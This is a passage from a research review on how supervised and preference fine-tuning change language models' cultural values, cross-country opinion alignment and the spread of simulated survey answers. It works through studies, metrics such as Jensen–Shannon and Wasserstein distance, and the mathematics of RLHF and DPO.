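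Random answers aren't neutral on the Inglehart–Welzel map. A model that guesses at random will average 5.5 on the ten-point question about the importance of God. If people average 7.5 with a standard deviation of 3, the model falls two-thirds of a standard deviation to the secular side on that question. Tuning that replaced its guesses with the average human answer would then look like a shift toward religious values.

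Researchers can test whether a model can handle multiple-choice questions by shuffling the options to see whether its choice follows the text or the letter, or by asking easy factual questions in the same format. If a base model can't pick out the capital of France this way, its answer to a question about divorce isn't evidence of its values. A comparison without such checks can still show that two checkpoints behave differently, but the difference may be in competence rather than values.

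### Seven countries and four training routes

Ryan and colleagues ran an early test that followed models through successive training stages. They compared nine models of about 7 billion weights each, on four routes from two base models:

| Base model | After SFT | After preference fine-tuning | Preference method | Source of judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Not released | Llama 2 Chat | RLHF | People |
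| Llama 2 | Tülu 2 | Tülu 2 DPO | DPO | GPT-4 |
| Mistral | OpenChat 3.5 | Starling | Reinforcement learning with a reward model | GPT-4 |
| Mistral | Mistral SFT | Zephyr | DPO | GPT-4 |

On three of the four routes, GPT-4 compared the answers, so human raters could have influenced those models only indirectly, for example through GPT-4's own training.

The questions came from GlobalOpinionQA, which contains 2,556 questions from cross-national surveys on subjects such as politics, media, technology, religion and race, with the distribution of people's answers in each country. Durmus and colleagues built it for *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), which found that the answers of Anthropic's model Claude leaned toward Western opinion. Most of the questions were asked in only a few countries, so Ryan and colleagues took the country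 with the most responses from each of seven regions (the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia) and kept the 245 questions that all seven had answered.

They measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions with their average. For a model's distribution P and a country's distribution Q, with M = (P + Q)/2, the divergence is

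JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

H is entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Unlike a comparison of averages, this measure reflects disagreement within a country, so a model matches a divided public best when it splits its probability among the answers in the same proportions as the public.

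One of the questions is whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue, with a fourth option for "depends on the situation". In the United States, 47 per cent of people say that it is not a moral issue and 16 per cent that it is unacceptable. In Jordan, 86 per cent say it is unacceptable. The table gives the similarity scores of two invented models, calculated from the survey figures for four of the countries:

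| Invented model | United States | China | Nigeria | Jordan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability on all four options | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Always "not a moral issue" | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

The guessing model is closest to China because Chinese opinion is fairly divided on this question. The second model is less similar to every country, but its similarity to the United States has fallen the least. Its similarity score is higher for the United States than for Jordan, and the difference is about twice the guessing model's.

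Ryan and colleagues report this kind of advantage, averaged over the 245 questions. From Llama 2 to Llama 2 Chat, the American advantage rose from 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points over Jordan and from 1.4 to 3.1 over China. Over Nigeria it went from −2.5 to 3.5, so the base model was closer to Nigerians than to Americans, while the chat model was closer to Americans. The same reversal occurred in all the models. The advantage over Germany and Australia did not change significantly, and Brazil also stayed about level with the United States.

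This is good evidence that the models moved in a shared direction. That direction is better described as away from Jordan, China and Nigeria than as toward the United States in particular, since similarity to Germany and Australia changed about as much as similarity to the United States. The movement is also relative. As the alcohol example shows, a model can become less like Americans and still end up closer to them than to people in other countries, especially if tuning concentrates its answers on one option.

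The base models' results may be partly noise. A model that spreads its probability evenly will resemble whichever publics are most divided, which could explain some of the closeness to Nigeria. In another experiment in the same study, the models read transcripts of a word-guessing game played by American, Indian and Nigerian speakers of English and had to name the secret word. The base models got about 5 per cent right for Llama and 8 per cent for Mistral, with hardly any difference between dialects. After tuning, the gap between dialects reached 17.1 points. The base models showed so little difference because they could hardly do the task, and small gaps between countries on the opinion questions could have a similar cause.

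### What the other routes say about SFT

The Llama 2 figures combine the effects of SFT and RLHF, since Meta did not release the SFT-only version. Yi-6B, a Chinese model, is more informative because its chat version had gone through SFT but no preference fine-tuning. When Ryan and colleagues repeated the opinion test on both versions, they found that tuning still moved the model away from Jordan, China and Nigeria relative to the United States, so preference fine-tuning can't be necessary for this kind of shift.

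The Yi result also fits poorly with the idea that a model takes on the values of the people who speak its training language. Yi's tuning data included a large set of instructions almost entirely in Chinese, yet its agreement with Chinese opinion fell relative to its agreement with American opinion. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B, which did go through RLHF, stayed at about the same distance from the three countries or moved slightly away.

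Including some non-English data did not prevent the shift in the main experiment either. About 13 per cent of Tülu 2's SFT data was in languages other than English, against 0.1 per cent of Zephyr's, and both followed the general trend. The extra languages did help Tülu 2 answer non-English reading questions. A model can evidently become better at a language without moving toward the opinions of its speakers, as the surveys of finished models also showed.

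In the word-guessing game, where the intermediate versions allow a comparison, most of the change came from SFT. It raised Mistral's accuracy by 29.3 points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerian speakers and 15.2 for Indian speakers, while preference fine-tuning changed little. The game tests competence rather than opinion, but the result shows that SFT alone can favour one group of users even when accuracy improves for every group.

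### A reward model's opinions of countries

Preference fine-tuning could pass on a reward model's biases. Ryan and colleagues examined the reward model used to train Starling. They collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag and which one people would never visit again. They used ChatGPT to turn each question into a template answer, then put 181 countries into every template. They ranked the countries by the reward model's scores, reversing the order for unflattering questions, and averaged each country's ranks.

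The United States came second, ahead of 99.4 per cent of the other countries. Among the countries that Gallup had polled Americans about, the reward model's ranking correlated at 0.93 with the American ranking from 2017 and 0.85 with the one from 2023. Britain, Canada, Japan and France topped this shorter list, and North Korea was at the bottom.

The full ranking shows a looser pattern than the Gallup correlations suggest. Many African and Middle Eastern countries were near the bottom, but Morocco came first, Botswana and Senegal were in the top ten, and Germany was slightly below Jordan. Liking a country is also different from sharing its people's values, since an American who loves Japan may still answer every question about family and religion like an American.

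The reward model's country preferences did not carry over to the chat model. Ryan and colleagues ranked the countries again for each language model, this time by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Rankings were similar among all the models built on Llama, and among all those built on Mistral, including Starling. Starling's ranking correlated poorly with its own reward model's.

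They attribute this to how rarely opinions about countries came up in the preference training. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the chat model writes during training, so if no prompt leads it to compare countries, the way the reward model scores them has little effect. This limits how far a bias in a reward model can spread. The two kinds of ranking aren't fully comparable, though. Perplexity also depends on how common a country's name is in the training text, which would make models from one family rank countries similarly whatever they had learned from preferences.

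### World Values Survey questions

Kim and Baek reached a more favorable conclusion about tuning. They used 209 WVS questions to compare several families of open models with people in 55 countries. They gave the answers to each question evenly spaced scores from −1 to 1. For the death penalty, "never justifiable" counted as −1, "neutral" as 0 and "justifiable" as 1, so a model that gave these answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 had a mean score of −0.3. Kim and Baek then correlated the models' mean scores with people's across the questions.

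The chat versions of Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B, Yi-6B and Yi-34B matched people's answers much better than the base versions did. The researchers conclude that alignment makes models more human-like in their cultural judgements. But each prompt named a country, so the test measured how well a model could predict that country's answers rather than how it answers by default.

Better comprehension could explain the whole improvement. A base model that spreads its probability evenly across the answers has a mean score of 0 on every question, so its scores can't correlate with any country's. Once tuning teaches it to use the answer format, its correlations with all countries can rise. This is compatible with Ryan and colleagues' finding, since its match with the United States can still improve fastest.

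Kim and Baek also found a lean toward Western countries, but Llama 2 70B Chat made South Korea look too liberal and Japan too religious. For South Korea, it put 65 per cent of its probability on sex before marriage being justifiable, where 85 per cent of Koreans said it never was. For Japan, it put 85 per cent on belief in heaven, where 68 per cent of Japanese people said they did not believe in it. Together, these errors seem closer to American attitudes than to secular Swedish ones.

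Pretraining can also change how well a model matches a region before any tuning begins. The base versions of Llama 3 matched Asian countries notably better than the base versions of Llama 2 did. Kim and Baek attribute this to Llama 3's larger share of non-English text, although Llama 3 also had more than seven times as much training text overall.

### Everyday dilemmas

DailyDilemmas comes closest to a null result. It consists of 1,360 dilemmas that GPT-4 wrote, each with two possible actions and the values that support them. In one, a friend has cooked a dish you dislike, and you can eat it out of respect for their effort or decline it out of honesty. The values that support the action a model chooses count as selected, and those that support the other action count as neglected. Chiu and colleagues sorted the values into several frameworks, including the four poles of the Inglehart–Welzel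 map.

The base version of Llama 3 70B favoured traditional values by 3.64 per cent and the tuned version by 0.08 per cent. Their results were similar on secular-rational, survival and self-expression values. Tuning had a clearer effect on emotions, with the tuned version favouring joy and optimism more often and sadness less often. Chiu and colleagues conclude that post-training does not seem to have influenced this model's cultural preferences, perhaps because pre-training and post-training data both come mostly from Western sources.

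That conclusion is reasonable for self-expression, which matters most here because nearly all finished models lean toward it. If the base model already leaned that way, tuning didn't need to create the lean. The change on tradition is small in absolute terms but harder to dismiss, because the finished models in the study differed by only about 6 points on the opposite pole, secular-rational values.

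The test also corresponds only loosely to the map. None of the dilemmas is a WVS question, and GPT-4 decided which values were at stake in each action. GPT-4 produced far more values related to survival and self-expression than to religion, family and authority, so the test is weakest on the axis where the change appeared. Because of these limits and the different prompts for the two versions, the study is weak evidence against a shift, though it does show that a shift needn't appear on every test.

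### Local norms and personal preferences

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026), a larger comparison, found movement in opposite directions. It uses scenarios in which a person's wishes conflict with a local custom. For instance, a visitor to India might want to start eating while the food is hot, although guests are expected to wait for the host. The model must choose between following the custom and allowing the preference. The full set has 318,720 versions, with varying countries, ages and genders.

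Tuning made Llama 3.1 8B much more willing to allow the personal preference, and Qwen3 4B slightly more so. It made the DeepSeek and Mistral models more likely to follow the custom, with the largest change in Mistral. If allowing the preference is a sign of individualism, tuning made some of these models more individualist and others less.

Some of this may again come from a guessing base model. A model choosing at random would allow the preference half the time. The tuned Mistral model allowed it in under 1 per cent of cases, so if its base version was guessing, the change would look like a large shift toward custom. The tuned Qwen model allowed the preference in at most a fifth of cases after moving slightly toward it, so its base version must have allowed it even less often, which guessing with the options in random order would not produce.

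The levels also depend heavily on the set-up. The tuned Llama model allowed the preference in 33 to 45 per cent of cases in most of the study's analyses, but in 74 to 78 per cent when the researchers tested the effect of adding details about age and gender. The measure can still show the direction of a change, but the size of the change means little.

Borah and colleagues looked for an explanation in the developers' descriptions of their models. Meta says it tuned Llama with SFT and RLHF for helpfulness and safety, whereas Mistral and DeepSeek describe little more than fine-tuning on instructions. Preference fine-tuning does not always go with a shift toward personal choice, however. OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, went through DPO as well as SFT, and the researchers group it with the models that moved toward custom. They present the link between tuning methods and value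 shifts as context rather than proof of a cause.

Their survey of 200 people gives a stronger reason not to treat the task as a test of individualism. Participants from five countries said what they would do themselves in such scenarios:

| Country | Hofstede individualism score | Would follow personal preference |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 91 | 22.9% |
| United Kingdom | 89 | 23.9% |
| South Africa | 65 | 33.9% |
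| India | 48 | 23.9% |
| Brazil | 38 | 42.1% |

Americans have the highest individualism score but were the least likely to put their own preference first, perhaps because many of them think it's polite to respect a host's customs. So a model that moves toward custom in these scenarios isn't necessarily moving away from American values, and the mixed results contradict Ryan and colleagues less than they appear to.

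### Beliefs about whether the world is good

The most recent comparison in this group is between Llama 3.1 70B and its tuned version. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave both models an 18-item questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive (animate and intentional rather than mechanical). They ran it 20 times on the base model and 10 times on the tuned model. Each scale runs from 0 to 5, and the human scores come from a sample of 5,171 adults.

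The base model scored within the human range on the good, safe and alive scales, and slightly below it on enticing. The tuned model scored significantly lower on the first three, below the human range and close to the average of eight recent chat models from six developers. The two versions did not differ on enticing.

These beliefs are not a cultural dimension, and the human sample was mostly American. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that everything in tuning pushes toward self-expression. If the tuned model's pessimistic answers about safety carried over to the WVS question on trust, they would move the model toward the survival end of the Inglehart–Welzel map.

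Noise could explain the base model's scores here too. Random answers would average 2.5 on every scale, so a base model with no outlook could easily score near the middle and fall within the human range. In that case, the tuned model's lower scores would show that tuning had produced a bleak view of the world, but not that it had replaced a more positive one.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that safety training may be responsible, because a model that learns to look for harm in many requests may come to describe the world as dangerous. They cite work on smaller Llama and Gemma models, where removing the internal direction associated with refusals moved answers on belief surveys closer to people's. But they acknowledge that one pair of checkpoints can't show which part of Meta's post-training caused the change. That training combined SFT, selection of answers with a reward model, and DPO.

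### Why political scales are a different matter

Political opinions have received more attention than cultural values. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar and colleagues compared the political opinions of base and RLHF models with those of 60 demographic groups in the United States. Ryan and colleagues consider this the earlier study closest to their own. Perez and colleagues found that RLHF made models express stronger political views, and Hartmann and colleagues described ChatGPT's orientation as left-libertarian.

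A model can shift left on American political questions without shifting on a cultural dimension. American political scales use questions that divide Americans, such as those on gun control, taxes and health insurance. The ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map cover none of these subjects, so coming to favour higher taxes on the rich would not by itself change a model's position on the map.

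Political tests and the cultural map overlap on abortion and homosexuality. A model that became more accepting of both would move left by US standards and also toward the secular and self-expression ends of the map. But the overlap depends on which questions a political test includes, so the test's total score can't substitute for a position on the map.

The comparison group also differs. A model that moves from the views of an average American to those of an American liberal becomes less like the American public. On GlobalOpinionQA, its similarity to the United States could fall while its similarity to Jordan fell further, widening the gap between the two. A consistent political shift can therefore produce inconsistent results on cultural tests.

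### The comparisons side by side

Llama models appear in all five studies, so the studies' shared findings may partly reflect Meta's methods. None of the studies places a base model and its tuned version on the Inglehart–Welzel map or scores them on Hofstede's dimensions. Work on Schwartz's values has also used paired base and tuned checkpoints, but it mainly addresses whether survey answers reveal a model's values.

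| Study | Pair | Instrument | Direction after tuning | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues | Llama 2 7B and Chat | 245 opinion questions | Toward the United States relative to Jordan, China and Nigeria | +4.2, +1.7 and +6.0 points |
| Ryan and colleagues | Yi-6B and Chat (SFT only) | Same | Same | Shown in a chart |
| Kim and Baek | Llama 2 13B and 70B, Yi-6B and 34B, with chat versions | 209 WVS questions, country named | Closer to people's answers | Much higher correlations, shown in a chart |
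| Chiu and colleagues | Llama 3 70B and Instruct | Dilemmas sorted by WVS dimension | Slightly less traditional, otherwise similar | 3.64% to 0.08% on traditional values |
| Borah and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, with tuned versions | Custom against personal preference | Toward personal preference | Large for Llama, mild for Qwen |
| Borah and colleagues | DeepSeek 7B and Mistral 7B, with tuned versions | Same | Toward local custom | Largest for Mistral |
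| Lopez-Sola and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B and Instruct | 18 items on beliefs about the world | World less good, safe and alive; no change on enticing | From within the human range to below it |

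## What tuning does to the spread of answers

Most comparisons of base and tuned models measure the average answer, but tuning can reduce the variety of a model's answers without changing their average. Suppose half of a country's people think divorce is never justifiable (1 on a ten-point scale) and half think it always is (10). A model that simulates this public by always answering 5 or 6 would get the average about right, but its answers would be far from everyone's actual view.

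Researchers usually test for this by having a model play many survey respondents in turn, a method known as silicon sampling. They then compare the spread of its answers with the spread among the real respondents.

### Two measures

An invented question with four possible answers shows how the spread ratio works:

| Answer | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% |
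| 4 | 25% | 0% |

The people and the model both average 2.5. The standard deviation is 1.12 for people and 0.5 for the model, so the spread ratio is 0.5 / 1.12, or 0.45. Some studies compare variances (squared standard deviations) instead, which makes the same loss of spread look bigger. For example, a spread ratio of 0.5 means the model's variance is a quarter of the human variance.

The Wasserstein-1 distance measures how far answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. If F(k) is the share of answers at k or below, then

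W₁ = Σ |F_model(k) − F_people(k)|

In the example, the differences at 1, 2 and 3 are 0.25, 0 and 0.25, so the distance is 0.5. To match people's answers, a quarter of the model's would have to move from 2 to 1 and another quarter from 3 to 4. The distance can reveal errors that the spread ratio misses. If people split evenly between 1 and 2 while the model splits evenly between 3 and 4, the spread ratio is a perfect 1, but the distance is 2.

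### From Llama 3.1 to Tülu 3

In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) measured the spread of answers from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B base model and from the Tülu 3 models that the Allen Institute for AI built from it. The institute published a checkpoint after each of three post-training stages: SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

The test used 10,000 respondent–question pairs from the World Values Survey. The respondents came from five Western countries (Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States) and seven others (Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria). For each pair, the model read a description of about 60 words that gave the respondent's age, sex, country, religion, trust in others, community activity and position on the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. The model then answered the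 question as that person, with a single number. The six questions covered the importance of family, whether men make better political leaders, confidence in religious institutions and in the government, and whether homosexuality and wife-beating are justifiable.

Accuracy in the table is the share of answers that exactly matched the real respondent's. Ziaei calculated the spread ratio and the distance for each question in each country, then averaged them.

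| Version | Accuracy | Distance (W₁) | Spread ratio | Western countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 50.3% | 0.52 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 51.2% | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 49.7% | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Tülu 3, final | 50.6% | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The spread fell by half at the SFT step, while accuracy rose by only 0.9 points. DPO slightly increased the spread, though the change is small compared with the uncertainty in each figure. Preference fine-tuning therefore did not cause the drop in spread in this model.

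SFT also led the model to understate the variety of answers more for non-Western countries than for Western ones, a gap the base model did not have. The simulated Nigerians and Indonesians resembled one another much more than the real ones do, and the simulated Germans only somewhat more. The other tuned models in the study, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, had a similar gap, except Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 9B, which had almost none.

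Some of the fall from 1.22 to 0.59 in the first step could come from a difference in prompt format. The base model got the description and question as plain text to continue, while the tuned versions got them as chat instructions. The three Tülu 3 versions all got the same prompt, so this difference doesn't affect the finding about DPO.

### Training on survey answers

Ziaei then trained the DPO version of Tülu 3 further, also with DPO, on 100,000 answers to 15 other WVS questions. The respondent's own answer was the preferred one, and a different answer from someone else was the rejected one. Accuracy rose to 57.9 per cent, the highest in the study, and the spread ratio fell to 0.50. The model kept between 70 and 87 per cent of the human spread for Western countries, but 16 per cent for Ethiopia and 11 per cent for Nigeria.

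On wife-beating, the model answered "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents. That is the most common answer worldwide, but the average in Kenya is 3.44 on the ten-point scale. GPT-4o also gave this answer for everyone, without training on the survey.

Narrowing the answers to the most common one also moves Kenya's average from 3.44 to 1, because that answer is at the end of the scale.

Training for accuracy encourages a narrower spread of answers because the safest guess about an individual is usually the most common answer. Always giving the most common answer to each question would be right 52.6 per cent of the time, more often than any version of Tülu 3 before the survey training. Using each country's most common answer instead would raise this to 63.2 per cent, with no spread within any country.

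In the smaller Qwen model, the spread of answers depended strongly on the training signal. The spread ratio started at 0.73. SFT on the survey answers reduced it to 0.68 and DPO to 0.62, so here the preference method narrowed the answers more. Reinforcement learning that rewarded exact matches left the ratio almost unchanged, at 0.70. Another reward depended on how popular an answer was in the respondent's country, so a model could maximize it by always giving the most popular answer. Reinforcement learning with that reward reduced the ratio to 0.21.

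A model that gives its single best guess also shouldn't be expected to reach a ratio of 1, since people who fit the same description often disagree. Ziaei estimated that a perfect predictor, giving the average answer of everyone with the same description, would have a spread ratio of 0.31. By this standard, Tülu 3's ratio of about 0.6 isn't low. But the survey-trained model's ratios are below the perfect predictor's for Nigeria (0.31), Ethiopia (0.38) and Kenya (0.33), so its answers seem not to reflect differences that the descriptions contain. This isn't conclusive, because the most common answer can be the same for every description even when the average answers differ.

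### Why a higher temperature doesn't restore the spread

Ziaei's main results use a temperature of zero, so they show only the most probable answer. If that alone explained the narrowing, the other answers would reappear at a temperature of 1.

For the survey-trained Tülu 3, raising the temperature to 1 changed 3.7 per cent of the answers and increased the spread ratio from 0.50 to 0.51. For the Qwen model after DPO, the ratio rose from 0.62 to 0.65, but the Wasserstein distance did not improve. Both models gave nearly all the probability to one option when predicting each person's answer. Ziaei did not repeat this test on the Tülu 3 versions without survey training.

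Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, show why temperature has so little effect. A model gives each possible next token a score, and the odds between two tokens depend on the gap g between their scores and the temperature T:

P(A) / P(B) = exp(g / T)

When the researchers asked GPT-4o to choose at random with stated probabilities, such as 70 per cent A and 30 per cent B, they found gaps of 14 or more between the two options' logits. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 14 makes A over a million times as likely as B. A 70–30 split would require a temperature of 14 / ln(70/30), or about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. GPT-4o also played survey respondents, answering questions from American opinion polls 50 times per person and question. It gave the same answer all 50 times for 57 per cent of the person-question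 pairs.

Jang and colleagues also compared training stages, using OLMo 2, another open model from the Allen Institute. They asked each version for 200 draws from each of several distributions and measured the share of probability in the wrong place. The average error was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after the final reinforcement learning. DPO added about as much error as SFT did, which seems to contradict the Tülu 3 result.

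However, Ziaei measured how much answers differ between simulated people, while Jang and colleagues measured how much they differ when the same prompt is repeated. If DPO raises the probability of a simulated person's top answer from 60 to 95 per cent, the first measure stays the same at temperature zero, but the second falls sharply. DPO can therefore make each simulated person's answers more consistent without making the simulated people more alike.

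Preference fine-tuning isn't necessary for the second kind of loss either. The error rose from 0.20 to 0.45 in a Mistral model whose developers describe only SFT. The training data matter too. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared free-text answers from two lines of Olmo 3 models and found that DPO removed 4 per cent of the base model's diversity in one line and 23 per cent in the other.

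Tuned models can often describe a distribution of answers that they fail to reproduce. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to state what percentage of Americans would choose each option, its error was 0.22, compared with 0.46 when it played the respondents one by one. Ziaei similarly drew each person's answer from percentages that GPT-4o had stated. This raised the spread ratio from 0 to 1.02 on the question about wife-beating, but the ratio overshot to 2.02 on the importance of family, where people mostly agree. Overall accuracy fell by 12 points.

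### Whether the base model's spread is real

A spread ratio of 1.22 means the base model's answers varied more than people's. At least some of that variation must be error, and perhaps much of it is, because base models often handle questionnaires badly. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) ran the same survey experiments on people and models. Base models gave many more invalid answers than tuned ones, and their valid answers were more erratic. The tuned models' answers varied less than people's.

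The base model had the lowest Wasserstein distance in Ziaei's study, 0.52, but its variety may not have been real, because random answers can also produce a low distance. Suppose 10, 30, 40 and 20 per cent of people choose answers 1 to 4. Guessing at random gives a distance of 0.30, while always choosing the most common answer gives 0.70.

The base model's accuracy is better evidence that it was not simply guessing. It was right 50.3 per cent of the time on these six questions, while random guesses would be right about 20 per cent of the time. SFT probably removed both noise and real variety, but we can't tell from these figures how much of each.

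The finding that tuned models vary less than people doesn't depend on the base model. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated Singaporeans with WVS respondents and found that the simulated answers varied less on every question. Overall, the simulations kept about 24 per cent of the variance, a spread ratio of roughly 0.49. They kept the most on homosexuality, about two-thirds, perhaps because the models had learned that Singaporeans disagree about it.

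The loss of spread can be much smaller when the model receives more information about each person. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), models received 28 other items of information about a respondent before predicting an answer. The variance of their simulated answers was 0.84 to 0.85 times that of the real answers, compared with 0.72 for a random forest, a standard prediction method. Some of the narrowing in other studies may therefore come from short descriptions of respondents rather than from tuning.

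Less variety can also be an improvement when people agree. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers and found that instruction tuning improved predictions on questions with a consensus but worsened them on questions that divide people. They attribute this to two opposing effects: tuned models follow the task better but put too much probability on one answer.

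### Default answers and the ability to change them

In all these simulations, the prompt specifies whom the model should imitate, so they don't measure its default answer. A model could give the same default answer every time and still imitate many kinds of people well. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) distinguish default collapse from steerability. Default collapse means that a model's answers concentrate on one perspective when the prompt doesn't specify any. Steerability is the ability to adopt a different perspective on request.

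The experiments used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions from CDEval, a benchmark that GPT-4 generated from Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. One question offers a choice between planning a trip in detail (high uncertainty avoidance) and leaving the itinerary open (low uncertainty avoidance). The researchers trained separate copies of a model toward each end of each dimension, then tested them on questions left out of training.

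After SFT, the copies of Llama 3.1 chose the side they were trained on for every new question when the prompt was neutral. Steerability, the share of questions on which a model chose the side requested in the prompt, fell from 88 to 0.9 per cent. The models' score on a test of matching answers to perspectives also fell, from 76 to 11 per cent.

The loss was much smaller when the models answered in their own words. Another model rated the answers on a seven-point scale, where 7 means the answer fully adopts the requested view and 4 means it is neutral. For requests to argue against the trained side, the average fell only from 6.28 to 5.12. So these models could still argue for a view they almost never selected in multiple choice.

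The researchers restored the models' steerability with brief training on questions that asked only which answer expressed a given perspective. Steerability rose to 95 per cent, while the models still chose the originally trained side by default on 90 per cent of questions.

RLHF and DPO had similar effects, which grew stronger as the researchers loosened the penalty for drifting from the starting model. DPO reduced GPT-4.1 mini's steerability to below 25 per cent with the loosest penalty, but left it above 80 per cent with the tightest. The model's default answers lost almost all their spread in both cases, so a model can take on a strong default and remain steerable.

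In the RLHF experiments, the researchers also varied the level of agreement in the preference data. When all the judgements favoured one side, Llama chose that side on 92 per cent of questions under the loosest penalty. When three-quarters favoured it, the figure was 93 per cent, so the minority had no visible effect. With a 55–45 split, it was 70 per cent. These figures are less certain than the SFT ones because many of the RLHF-trained models put less than 40 per cent of their probability on the two answer letters, and the scores exclude the rest.

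All this training was deliberately one-sided, unlike ordinary post-training, which combines many aims. GPT-4o, for instance, could still imitate Jordanians well when asked. But released models do seem to lose some steerability. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models adapted less well to examples in the prompt than their pretrained versions did.

### Opinions that tuned models avoid

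Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, studied which opinions disappear after tuning by comparing base and tuned versions of six Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Mixtral models. In the first of two studies, each prompt gave the model an identity and an attitude toward a group, such as a Republican who dislikes Democrats, then asked for an opinion. A third of the prompts expressed liking, a third dislike and a third neither.

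About a third of the base models' answers were negative, in line with the prompts, compared with about 9 per cent of the tuned models' answers. The base models' opinions matched the stated attitude nearly 80 per cent of the time, and the tuned models' almost 20 percentage points less often, with the widest gap on prompts that expressed dislike. Given the same incomplete sentence as the base models, the tuned models added moral commentary in about 40 per cent of cases and wrote as an AI assistant rather than as the person in two-thirds. Extra instructions reduced both behaviours but made outright refusals more common.

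Leaving out hostile answers reduces the spread and makes the simulated public friendlier on average. This loss of answers depends on the subject. When Lyman and colleagues asked the same personas about cargo shorts, the tuned models were slightly more likely than the base models to give an opinion.

The second study compared the models with 1,322 Americans who each listed four words describing Democrats and four describing Republicans. The researchers dropped one Gemma pair that could rarely complete the task. The remaining base models described the parties more negatively than people did, and the tuned models described them more positively. People and base models both used more negative words for Republicans than for Democrats, but this difference nearly disappeared in the tuned models.

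In other respects, tuning made the simulations more realistic. Tuned models mentioned group identities such as race or religion less often than base models did, which was closer to what people wrote. Readers could also tell more easily which party the simulated person supported, as they could with the real respondents. Lyman and colleagues conclude that neither kind of model is always better for simulating people. Their comparison can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference fine-tuning, because each tuned model had been through its developer's whole process.

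## Training experiments that separate supervised from preference tuning

Most developers publish only a base model and a finished assistant, so outsiders can rarely tell the effects of SFT from those of preference fine-tuning. Researchers can separate them by training models themselves and changing one thing at a time. Two recent sets of experiments do this for opinions and values. Their results are easier to interpret if we know what preference fine-tuning would do when it works perfectly, and working that out takes a little mathematics.

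### From a majority of judges to near-unanimity

To train on judgements such as "A is better than B", developers first turn them into rewards. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a reward r and assumes that a judge prefers A to B with probability

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to both leaves it unchanged. If 60 per cent of raters prefer A, then exp(r_A − r_B) must equal 60/40, or 1.5, and the gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

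RLHF then trains the chat model to earn high rewards without moving too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write this goal as maximising

E[r(y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E[r(y)] is the average reward of the tuned model π's answers. The starting model, π_ref, is normally the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the tuned model's probabilities are from the starting model's, and is zero when they are identical. β sets how heavily training penalises that distance.

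The best possible model under this goal gives each answer y the probability

π(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescales. For two answers, the odds of A over B change by a factor of exp((r_A − r_B)/β). With a reward gap of 0.405 and β = 0.1, the factor is exp(4.05), or about 58. If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer, the tuned model gives A about 98 per cent of the time, although 40 per cent of the raters preferred B.

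The table shows how often the tuned model would give A for other majorities and other values of β, always from even starting odds:

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | Over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |

At β = 1, the model reproduces the raters' split. But developers usually choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). The formula then raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100.

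DPO has the same ideal result, although it uses no separate reward model. For each pair, with y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one, it minimises

−ln σ(β·ln[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β·ln[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). An answer's reward is now β times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become since training started. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one.

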